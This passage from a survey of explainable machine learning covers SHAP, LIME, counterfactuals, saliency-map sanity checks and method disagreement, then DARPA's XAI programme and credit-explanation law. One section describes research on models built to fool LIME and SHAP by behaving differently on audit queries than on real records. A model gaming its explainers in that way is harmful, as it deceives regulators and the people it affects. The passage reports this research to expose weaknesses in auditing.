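Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are on. The factorials give the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, each share is ½.

On their own, A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.1. The other 0.3 of the gap appears only when both are present, and the Shapley method splits it equally, which is a convention for sharing credit rather than a finding about the network. Removing the inquiry would lower the risk by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3, so A's value of 0.45 doesn't measure the effect of removing it.

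A different baseline can change the values completely. Suppose the lender compares her with a borrower who also had a recent inquiry but has a good external estimate. The baseline risk is now 0.5. Both borrowers have the same value for A, so switching it on changes nothing, and B gets the whole gap of 0.4 while A gets 0. The prediction is still 0.9, but the inquiry, previously the main reason for it, now contributes nothing. A refusal letter that lists Shapley values without naming the baseline doesn't show whom she was compared with.

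Statisticians had divided credit this way before. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) cites a 2001 article that applied the idea to regression. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a general method on it called SHAP. They noticed that LIME and five other techniques all explain a prediction as a baseline plus one number for each feature. They then proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions together:

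- The baseline and the numbers sum to the model's output.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

LIME's usual settings can break these conditions, as the sum of 0.8 shows. Lundberg and Lee worked out the closeness weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. In the loan example, these weights force the linear model to match the full case and the baseline exactly and treat the other two rows equally, so the regression gives 0.45 and 0.25. This version, called Kernel SHAP, can work from a sample of feature combinations, which helps with data such as the FICO loan data, where 23 features have about 8.4 million combinations. A linear model with independent features needs no sampling, because each Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between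 its value and its average, which anyone who has the model can calculate by hand.

SHAP's usual baseline is the model's average prediction, and a column that is "off" has an unknown value that the program must fill in. Suppose two columns always hold the same value and the model uses only one of them. If the program fills in missing values at random from other records, the unused column gets no credit. If it infers them from the known columns, the unused column gets half the credit, because its value reveals the other column's value. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by inference from the known columns but often assume that features are independent to simplify the calculation. A user who wants to know whether the model uses a column needs random filling, while inference from known columns shows how informative that column is about the output.

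### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

An applicant may care less about how to divide 0.7 than about what would get her the loan. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly altered case that gets a different decision. A program starts from her file, x, and usually looks for the altered file x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′) + λ (f(x′) − target)²

where f is the model, the target is the output she needs and λ sets how strictly the search must reach it. The program reports the differences between x and x′.

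If the lender declines anyone with a risk above 0.5, changing only the inquiry lowers her risk to 0.3 and changing only the external estimate lowers it to 0.5, so either change is enough. Which one she hears about depends on how the program measures distance. She may only have to wait for the inquiry to age, but she may not know how to improve an estimate that another company calculates. Molnar and colleagues report that, according to social science research, people find counterfactuals good explanations because they draw a contrast and give few reasons. However, a refusal letter that gives few reasons may leave out the easier change.

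Finding a counterfactual can be difficult because a prediction may not change until several inputs do. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a search that removed the most influential word, then the next, until the predicted category changed. It did poorly on decision trees, where removing one word often had no effect. When the input is text, the altered sentence must also make sense. The methods that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) describe in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* use a second model to generate counterfactual text.

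A counterfactual identifies one change that would have been enough to reverse a lender's refusal. It does not show the model's general rule or how much each feature contributed to the refusal. The same change may not work next year, because the lender may have retrained the model by then.

### Why these methods spread

TREPAN, permutation importance, LIME, Kernel SHAP and many counterfactual searches need only a model's inputs and outputs. A bank can use the same tool on a random forest and on the network that replaces it, and an outsider can use it on a secret model if the owner allows enough queries. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM need access to a network's derivatives, but they work on many existing network designs.

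None of these methods requires retraining, so the model keeps its accuracy. An earlier heat-map technique, CAM, worked only on networks with a particular final layer. To use it on the popular network VGG-16, researchers had to replace layers and retrain, which raised the error on ImageNet from 30.38% to 33.40%. Selvaraju and colleagues got similar maps from the original network with no increase in error. Three points could lower a group's rank on a leaderboard, so a method that left the score unchanged appealed to researchers who depended on scores. However, leaving the predictions unchanged does not guarantee that the explanations are correct, and later tests found serious faults in them.

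Madsen and colleagues add that post-hoc methods suit institutions that already check models after building them, as banks must. People can also use these methods after a model has made a harmful mistake, when it is too late to choose a different one. Readable models often need to be designed for a specific task, and Madsen and colleagues say companies rarely attempt this.

The methods were also convenient. On a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one from an image network. The developers of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM all published their code. In 2020, Molnar and colleagues listed general packages such as iml and DALEX for the programming language R and Alibi and InterpretML for Python, and tools from large technology companies and startups that specialised in interpretability.

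### How the literature grew

The roughly 350 articles that Vilone and Longo reviewed appeared sporadically in the 1970s and 1980s, became somewhat more frequent in the 1990s, and formed a recognised body of work only after 2010. The largest share of the effort went into developing new explanation methods. The boom in Molnar and colleagues' paper counts began about three years after AlexNet. By 2021, Madsen and colleagues could describe about 20 post-hoc methods for language networks alone.

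These counts probably exaggerate how new the subject was. Vilone and Longo began by searching for "explainable artificial intelligence" and similar phrases, and Molnar and colleagues also counted papers by such keywords. These searches would miss a 1995 paper on "extracting rules from trained networks", though Vilone and Longo could still find it through other papers' references. El Mekkaoui and colleagues searched for rule extraction by name and found many papers in the 1990s, then a decline and a recent revival. They suggest that the decline followed a loss of interest in neural networks, which fits the move to support vector machines in the late 1990s.

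## How well explanations of finished models hold up under test

Post-hoc methods spread partly because they don't affect a model's accuracy, but that doesn't help a borrower whose loan refusal letter gives the wrong reasons. Some critics object to post-hoc explanations on principle, and others have tested particular methods and the people who use them.

### The fidelity argument

Rudin argues that nobody should rely on explanations of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. The argument has four steps:

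1. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and then nobody would need the black box.
2. Any explanation of a black box that people do need must therefore be wrong somewhere.
3. Users cannot tell where it is wrong.
4. So they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. If a lender used it to write 1,000 refusal letters, about 100 might give wrong reasons, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

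The 90% figure may even overstate how well the surrogate explains the model, because a surrogate can match a model's predictions while using different features. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and wrongly suggest that the model uses race too. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS.

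The second step works for surrogates that try to reproduce every output of a model, but an explanation can be true and still incomplete. In the earlier loan example, switching off the recent inquiry lowers the network's estimate of the applicant's risk from 90% to 30%. That statement is exactly true, and anyone who can query the network can confirm it. It could never replace the network, because it leaves out almost everything else the network does.

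A bad surrogate isn't enough reason to distrust the black box itself. It doesn't make the black box's predictions any worse, and a lender can have other grounds for trusting them, such as the error rate on new borrowers. People also rely on approximations they know to be false, and *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) points out that scientists do this all the time. Oh uses "bounded factivity" to mean accepting an explanation as true within stated limits, as engineers do with Newton's laws.

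Users of explanation software mostly do not know those limits, so the third step is the strongest part of the argument. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who worked with such software. Of the 26, 24 disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was. One said they constantly worried about using an incorrect explanation. There is also no agreed standard for judging explanations. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) found eleven criteria in 15 surveys of the field, but no threshold for acceptable quality on any of them.

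Better software could report where its explanations are likely to fail, but may not be able to prevent them from failing. Oh cites recent proofs that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful takes an impractical amount of computation.

### Saliency maps of networks that know nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether a saliency map depends on the network at all. They replaced the weights of an image network trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output. By the end, this had erased everything the network learned in training, so a map that explained why it had classified an image as a bird should have changed.

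Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass to get a cleaner picture, produced almost the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM and which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to bring out a cat's stripes and pointed ears. Those details may therefore reflect the photograph more than the network.

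In a second test, the researchers trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the random labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. The map produced by guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero. An analyst who saw only that map might well have concluded that the network could recognise zeros.

Some methods fail partly because they multiply each pixel's brightness by its gradient, or do something close to it. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. In the digit pictures, the background has a brightness of 0 and the strokes are near 1. If the random gradient is 0.4 at a background pixel and −0.7 at a stroke pixel, the background pixel gets 0 × 0.4 = 0 and the stroke pixel gets about 1 × (−0.7) = −0.7. The digit therefore shows up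 whatever the network has learned. Randomising the weights scrambles the signs, but many maps display only absolute values, which hides this change. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counted only two of the tested methods as fully passing both checks. But the result depends on the pictures used. If a photograph contains a single object, a map of that object's outline looks reasonable for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both picked out the right object in these pictures and passed. The paper accepts that a map must depend on the model, but concludes that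 this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

A saliency map that passes a test can still explain very little. Rudin shows maps of one photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" that look essentially the same. Readers can't see this problem when a paper prints only the map for the correct label.

### Models built to look fair

The owner of a model may also want the explanation to be wrong. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial records that often look unlike any real one. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that behaved differently on real and artificial records. The models decided by race or sex alone on real data about defendants, communities and borrowers. In most cases LIME and SHAP still ranked a harmless feature first, though SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

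Nobody would build such a model by accident, so we can learn little from the experiment about an honest lender's explanations. But it matters to a regulator who accepts a LIME or SHAP report as evidence of fairness. The models still discriminated on real records, though, so a regulator who compared their decisions for different groups would have caught them without any explanation. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to prevent this kind of attack, but other kinds may still work.

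### When two methods give different reasons

Even when a model isn't designed to mislead, the reasons a loan applicant receives may depend on which explanation method the lender uses. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had two explanations that differed on whether bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial or against it.

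The researchers turned the data scientists' complaints into measures. "Feature agreement" is the share of features that two lists of top features have in common, and "rank agreement" counts only those in the same position. For example, if one method ranks the top three features as recent inquiry, external estimate and account age, and another ranks them as external estimate, recent inquiry and number of accounts, the lists share two of three features. Feature agreement is therefore 0.67, but rank agreement is 0 because neither shared feature is in the same position.

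Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets. With a network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top-five features that two methods have in common, was higher. But these records have only seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three, and the score could not have fallen below 0.6.

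On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, since one extra word at the top of a list shifts every other word out of position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of a picture, had a correlation of only 0.001 in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

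Two lists of important features can conflict and both be correct. Suppose a linear model gives feature A a weight of 2 and feature B a weight of 0.5, and an applicant's values are 0.1 and 3. The gradient ranks A first, because a small change in A would move the score more than an equal change in B. Multiplying each weight by its value gives 0.2 for A and 1.5 for B, so B contributes more to her score. A reader who doesn't know which of these a list measures may misread it.

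Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something strange should seem strange too. A doctor who rejected any explanation in which asthma lowered the risk of death would have missed the fault in the pneumonia models.

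In the paper, 12 of only 14 respondents (86%) had no principled way to resolve disagreements in their own work. Seven of those 12 had personal rules of thumb and five had no method. The other two respondents tried to measure fidelity.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. A lender using such a model would have fewer conflicting explanations to reconcile. But agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right when the model was trained to produce it, since two methods can make the same mistake.

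### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these faults are unavoidable. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to features add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature's number depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to prefer them.

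A SHAP value may not show how changing a feature would change the prediction, even when the model has only one feature. Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from a borrower's number of accounts. A woman with 20 accounts has a predicted risk of 0.6, and the average is 0.4. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so the number of accounts gets 0.2. But the risk might be rising around her position, from 0.5 at 19 accounts to 0.7 at 21, or falling from 0.7 to 0.5. If the two models have the same average, SHAP gives 0.2 for both, so she cannot tell from that value whether opening or closing an account would lower her predicted risk.

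Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist at every input for any sufficiently flexible class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output is rising or falling. Their sensitivity is the chance that they detect a rise when there is one, and their specificity is the chance that they correctly report no rise when there is none, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

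specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip would detect half of the rises and correctly rule out a rise in half of the other cases. Anyone who detects 90% of rises by this method can be sure of correctly ruling out a rise in no more than 10% of the other cases.

This result concerns worst cases, and the networks people actually train might behave better. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the attributions predicted the direction of the effect and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, and few people would try to interpret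 one pixel's attribution.

In SHAP's defense, it was designed to divide credit, not to predict the effect of a change. But users do draw conclusions about such effects from it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival measure. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the values.

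They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For a single feature, the chance of detecting a meaningful effect with n random queries is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the size of the change in the feature, and L is the steepest the model can be. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The cost rises steeply when features may act together. Ten features need roughly 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%. The approach also assumes that the model treats test queries like real cases, which the models that Slack and colleagues built did not.

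### What people do with explanations

An accurate explanation is of little use if its readers misunderstand it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, the intended users of many interpretability tools. They interviewed six about problems that came up in their everyday work, watched 11 others use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more. The participants tended to trust the tools too much. Krishna and colleagues cite the study as evidence that data scientists do not understand explanation methods well and cannot use them effectively to debug models.

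One of the two tools was SHAP, and the other was InterpretML's additive models, which are interpretable by design and closely related to the pneumonia model. Caruana, who had led the work on that model, co-authored the study. Even trained data scientists may therefore misread a curve that a doctor can read.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested readable models more directly, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. For most of the apartments, the predictions were identical in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

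The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box followed that model's. Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants.

The last apartment was chosen to make the model fail. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

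The other two experiments suggest that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared. A lender who gives loan officers a scorecard might also benefit from flagging unusual applicants.

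These results count against the assumption that a readable model automatically helps its users, but they don't support post-hoc explanations, because the black-box groups received no explanation. The participants were also online workers who judged one apartment after another for a small flat fee, whereas the doctors in the pneumonia project had to examine the whole model before anyone used it. Someone with time to audit the apartment model would probably question why it adds $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat.

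### Readability is also a claim to test

Madsen and colleagues quote Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, which language networks use to calculate how much weight to give each word when processing a sentence. Several papers tested whether these weights explain a network's predictions and reached contradictory conclusions, even though the weights look like a ready-made explanation because they are part of the network's own computation.

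The loan scorecard passes one such test easily, because anyone can redo the sum and get the same score. Only an experiment with loan officers can show whether they make better decisions with it. Readable models still have an advantage in such experiments, because a tester who finds that people misread a scorecard can change the layout or the users' training, while with a post-hoc explanation the tester must also check whether the explanation was right.

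### Explanations as leads

Oh argues that a scientist can treat an explanation as a lead and test it by other means. Many of these results don't undermine this defence, because it doesn't require the explanation to be proof. Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks to tell the two groups apart from microscope images and used several explanation methods to see which structures mattered.

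The best network relied more on nerve tissue and other hormone-producing cells than on beta cells, the insulin-making cells on which diabetes research has concentrated. The heat maps also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances and, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass, found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes. Because that finding is based on the measurements, it would hold even if the heat maps had misrepresented the network.

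Oh also argues that readable models and post-hoc explanations are alike because both simplify something more complicated. That is largely true for a scientist who wants to learn about diabetes, but not for a borrower who has been refused a loan. A scorecard simplifies the world, but it is also the exact procedure that refused her, so she can check the decision against it. If she is instead given a surrogate, which simplifies the lender's model, she may contest a reason that model never used.

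The diabetes researchers could test the explanation by going back to the tissue and measuring it. A borrower who is refused a loan usually has no way to query the lender's model, though the lender could run the queries for her and report exactly which changes would have reversed the decision. Oh limits the defence to scientific work with models that researchers can access, and concedes that the defence relies on one case study. Oh also leaves open how to measure whether an explanation has stayed within its bounds.

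## Who paid for explanations, and which laws asked for them

A lender could query its own model to tell a refused borrower what would have changed the decision, but it has little reason to pay for that work unless a customer or a law requires it. The American military began paying for explanations in the 2010s. Lawmakers had begun requiring them earlier, starting with credit decisions.

### DARPA's programme

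On 10 August 2016, DARPA, which had funded the early speech recognition contests, published a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. DARPA attributed the need for explanations partly to AI's success. Early systems could print their reasoning but cost too much to build and failed in messy conditions, and the methods that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA wanted to help people who use these systems but don't build them, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue.

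David Gunning managed DARPA's XAI programme, which began in May 2017 and lasted four years. In a briefing for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 development teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose 11, plus one team to study the psychology of explanation. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for the programme in the 2018 fiscal year, $18.8 million in 2019 and a request for $26.1 million in 2020, or about $62 million over three years. According to Inside Defense, DARPA requested $409 million for all its AI research in 2020, so the programme made up about 6% of that.

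Each team had to build a model and an interface that explained it, and a single error rate could not rank the results. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, list five measures of an explanation's effectiveness:

- whether it meets set criteria for a good explanation
- how satisfied users are with it
- how well users can predict what the system will do in new situations
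- how well they perform the task
- whether they know when to trust the system and when not to

The Naval Research Laboratory supervised the tests. Some participants worked with full explanations, some with partial ones and some with none, and a control group used a conventional black box.

This plan was more demanding than asking people whether they liked an explanation, since they could easily like a misleading one. But it did not measure fidelity separately. Users rated how accurate an explanation seemed, although they usually had no way to check.

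In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and three colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' performance only on tasks hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong, and the effort of reading them could make users perform worse.

### Which kinds of model got the money

In the call, DARPA described three strategies. "Deep explanation" meant changing deep networks to learn features people could name, or training a second network to produce explanations. "Interpretable models" meant learning more structured models from the start, and one example was a rule-list method that Rudin had helped develop. "Model induction" meant probing any black box from outside and fitting an approximate model, as LIME does. DARPA wanted several approaches to deep explanation because deep learning was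 "so prominent". It thought interpretable models were worth pursuing "even if their performance is less than optimal".

| Team | What it worked on |
|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, SRI International, Raytheon BBN | Deep networks that justify their answers about pictures and video |
| Oregon State, PARC | Explanations for game-playing agents and simulated drones that use deep networks |
| Charles River Analytics | A causal model learned by experimenting on a trained network |
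| Texas A&M | Simple models that mimic deep ones |
| Rutgers | Training examples chosen to show how a model decides |
| UCLA | Deep networks combined with structured graphs |
| Carnegie Mellon | Readable decision policies, and explanations of black-box ones |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees |

The budget document gives only one figure for the whole programme, so the share for readable models has to be estimated. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress report (Gunning, 2017), lists six of the 11 teams under deep explanation and describes UT Dallas's models as interpretable and not deep learning. If all the teams had received equal grants, UT Dallas would have had 9% of the development money. Counting half of the work at UCLA and Carnegie Mellon as well would raise the share for readable models to 18%. These percentages are rough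 because the grants were expected to range from $800,000 to $2 million and were probably unequal.

DARPA's choice of tasks may explain much of the imbalance. It asked for systems that classify events in multimedia data or control simulated vehicles, and the teams worked mostly with photographs, video, text and games. Even UT Dallas tested its logic models on videos of people cooking. Scorecards and short rule lists were of little use on such data, so DARPA could have ended up funding mostly deep networks even if it had no preference between the strategies.

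DARPA's explainable AI programme joined a research boom that had already started. *Explanation User Interfaces*, a 2025 review, credits DARPA with first formalising explainable AI as a sub-field, in 2017, but the paper counts compiled by Molnar and colleagues began to grow about two years earlier, and DARPA's call already cited LIME. The programme probably made the boom larger and helped to spread the name "explainable AI", but we cannot tell from budget records how many of the later papers researchers would have written anyway.

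### A chart without data

Gunning's briefing for applicants included a chart that later talks and papers reprinted. It places about a dozen kinds of model by prediction accuracy and explainability. Reduced to the two extremes that DARPA named in its call, it looks like this:

```
accuracy
  ^
  |  deep learning
  |
  |
  |                      decision trees
  +--------------------------------------> explainability (notional)
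```

Rudin calls the chart fictional because no data produced it, though it looks like the result of running every method on the same data. Neither axis has units, and it isn't clear which data set or algorithms could have generated it. Rudin asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. A researcher can also create an artificial trade-off by deleting parts of a complex model until its accuracy falls.

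DARPA printed the word "notional" on the explainability axis, and Gunning and Aha call the chart a "notional graph". They are also more cautious than the call, writing that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between performance and explainability. The teams were supposed to check whether their explainable models performed better or worse than black boxes, so DARPA did not treat the loss of accuracy as inevitable. Still, the chart showed applicants what problem they were supposed to solve. Someone who believes trees must be less accurate will propose to explain a network, and may never test how accurate a good tree would be.

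### Reasons for refusing credit in America

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before deep networks were trained on loan records. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

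The commentary also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scorecard. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Both methods are lawful, even when they rank the reasons differently. Suppose higher points are better, and an applicant gets 10 for recent inquiries and 20 for payment history. Compared with people who just passed, who average 18 and 25, she falls short by 8 and 5, so inquiries come first. Compared with all applicants, who average 14 and 32, she falls short by 4 and 12, so payment history comes first.

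On a scorecard that adds up separate points for each factor, an applicant's shortfall on a factor, measured from the average of all applicants, is that factor's Shapley value with the sign reversed. Lenders who calculated this shortfall were therefore using a simple kind of feature attribution decades before SHAP, and the choice of baseline already affected the result. They had an advantage, though, because the points were the actual terms of the model.

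In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, stated in a circular that they apply equally to complex algorithms. A lender cannot be excused from giving specific reasons because it doesn't understand its own model well enough. The rules do not require a readable model, but they make a black box legally riskier, because a lender that takes its reasons from LIME or SHAP has to show that the model based its decision on them.

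### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Consent is one exception, but an organisation that relies on it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

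Lawyers disagreed about whether these articles add up to a right to an explanation. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, and the safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include an explanation. On a narrow reading, a refused borrower could get a general description of the scoring system and nothing about her own case. Others argued that information is "meaningful" to someone who wants to contest a decision only if it helps her understand that decision. Rudin also pointed out that even if the regulation did require an explanation, it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

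The EU's Court of Justice settled part of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her, which included a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". The Austrian court found this inadequate, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had done enough. CK then went to court to have the decision enforced.

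The second court asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which that value would stay the same. These four items are roughly what someone would need to write out a scorecard. The expert said CK should also get a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

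As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court had already decided in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. So a credit agency cannot avoid Article 22 by arguing that the phone company made the final decision.

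In CK's case the Court required less than the expert had proposed. A person may ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. A complicated formula would not meet this standard, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

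A company can no longer refuse to give an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to take the claim to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. An Austrian rule generally denied people access to their data when this would endanger a trade secret, but the EU's top court held that such a blanket denial was incompatible with the GDPR.

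The words "actually applied" partly answer Rudin. If an agency took its reasons from a surrogate model and named a factor its own model never used, it would not be describing the procedure it applied. But the agency may keep its black box if it can explain the result honestly, for example by changing CK's data and reporting what the model returns. The judgment leaves open how to state the "principles" of a network with millions of weights.

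### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU added an explicit right to an explanation in its AI Act of 2024. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions in which a person took part. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

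Article 86 does not require an interpretable model either. A bank might comply by writing that it based its decision mostly on the score and that recent missed payments were the main reason. The accuracy of that stated reason would still depend on the same explanation methods.

In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for credit scoring. It is unclear whether this also delays the right in Article 86. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, which suggests that it isn't delayed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the same chapter as the duties, so a lender could argue that the right is delayed too. In the meantime, refused borrowers can rely on the GDPR.

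### What a company can sell

The EU directive on trade secrets, quoted in the CJEU's judgment, protects information only if the information is secret, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A three-line rule loses this protection as soon as its owner publishes it, and a buyer who has seen it once can use it forever. Rudin argues that companies that charge for each prediction could therefore lose their profits if customers switched to readable models. American courts, for example, pay to license COMPAS, although a free rule list does about as well on the Florida records.

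Rudin's larger complaint is that the company that profits from a secret model doesn't necessarily suffer from its mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information about a defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant could spend longer in prison as a result, at no cost to the vendor. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter. Its secret model rated the air as good where people reported ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong.

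These cases are evidence against secrecy more than against complexity. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. FICO has built a large business on weighted sums whose details it keeps secret. A company can make money from a simple model as long as nobody outside sees it, and a law that requires explanations but not full disclosure leaves that business largely intact.

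Explanation software is easier to sell because a vendor can offer the same tool to a bank with a random forest and a hospital with a neural network, and neither customer has to replace or publish its model. The best-known methods are free, and DARPA asked its teams for open source software, so vendors presumably charge for support and for fitting the tools into a customer's systems. Companies can sell software for building readable models in the same way. Rudin mentions one that does, Interpretable AI, but isn't impressed by its reported results, in which CART often matched or beat the company's decision trees.

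The licences and the trade secret claim in CK's case are documented. The claims that companies chose opaque models to protect their profits, and that their preferences then shaped academic research, are inferences. A company might choose a neural network because it predicts better, or because its staff know how to train one. Rudin herself points out that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models.

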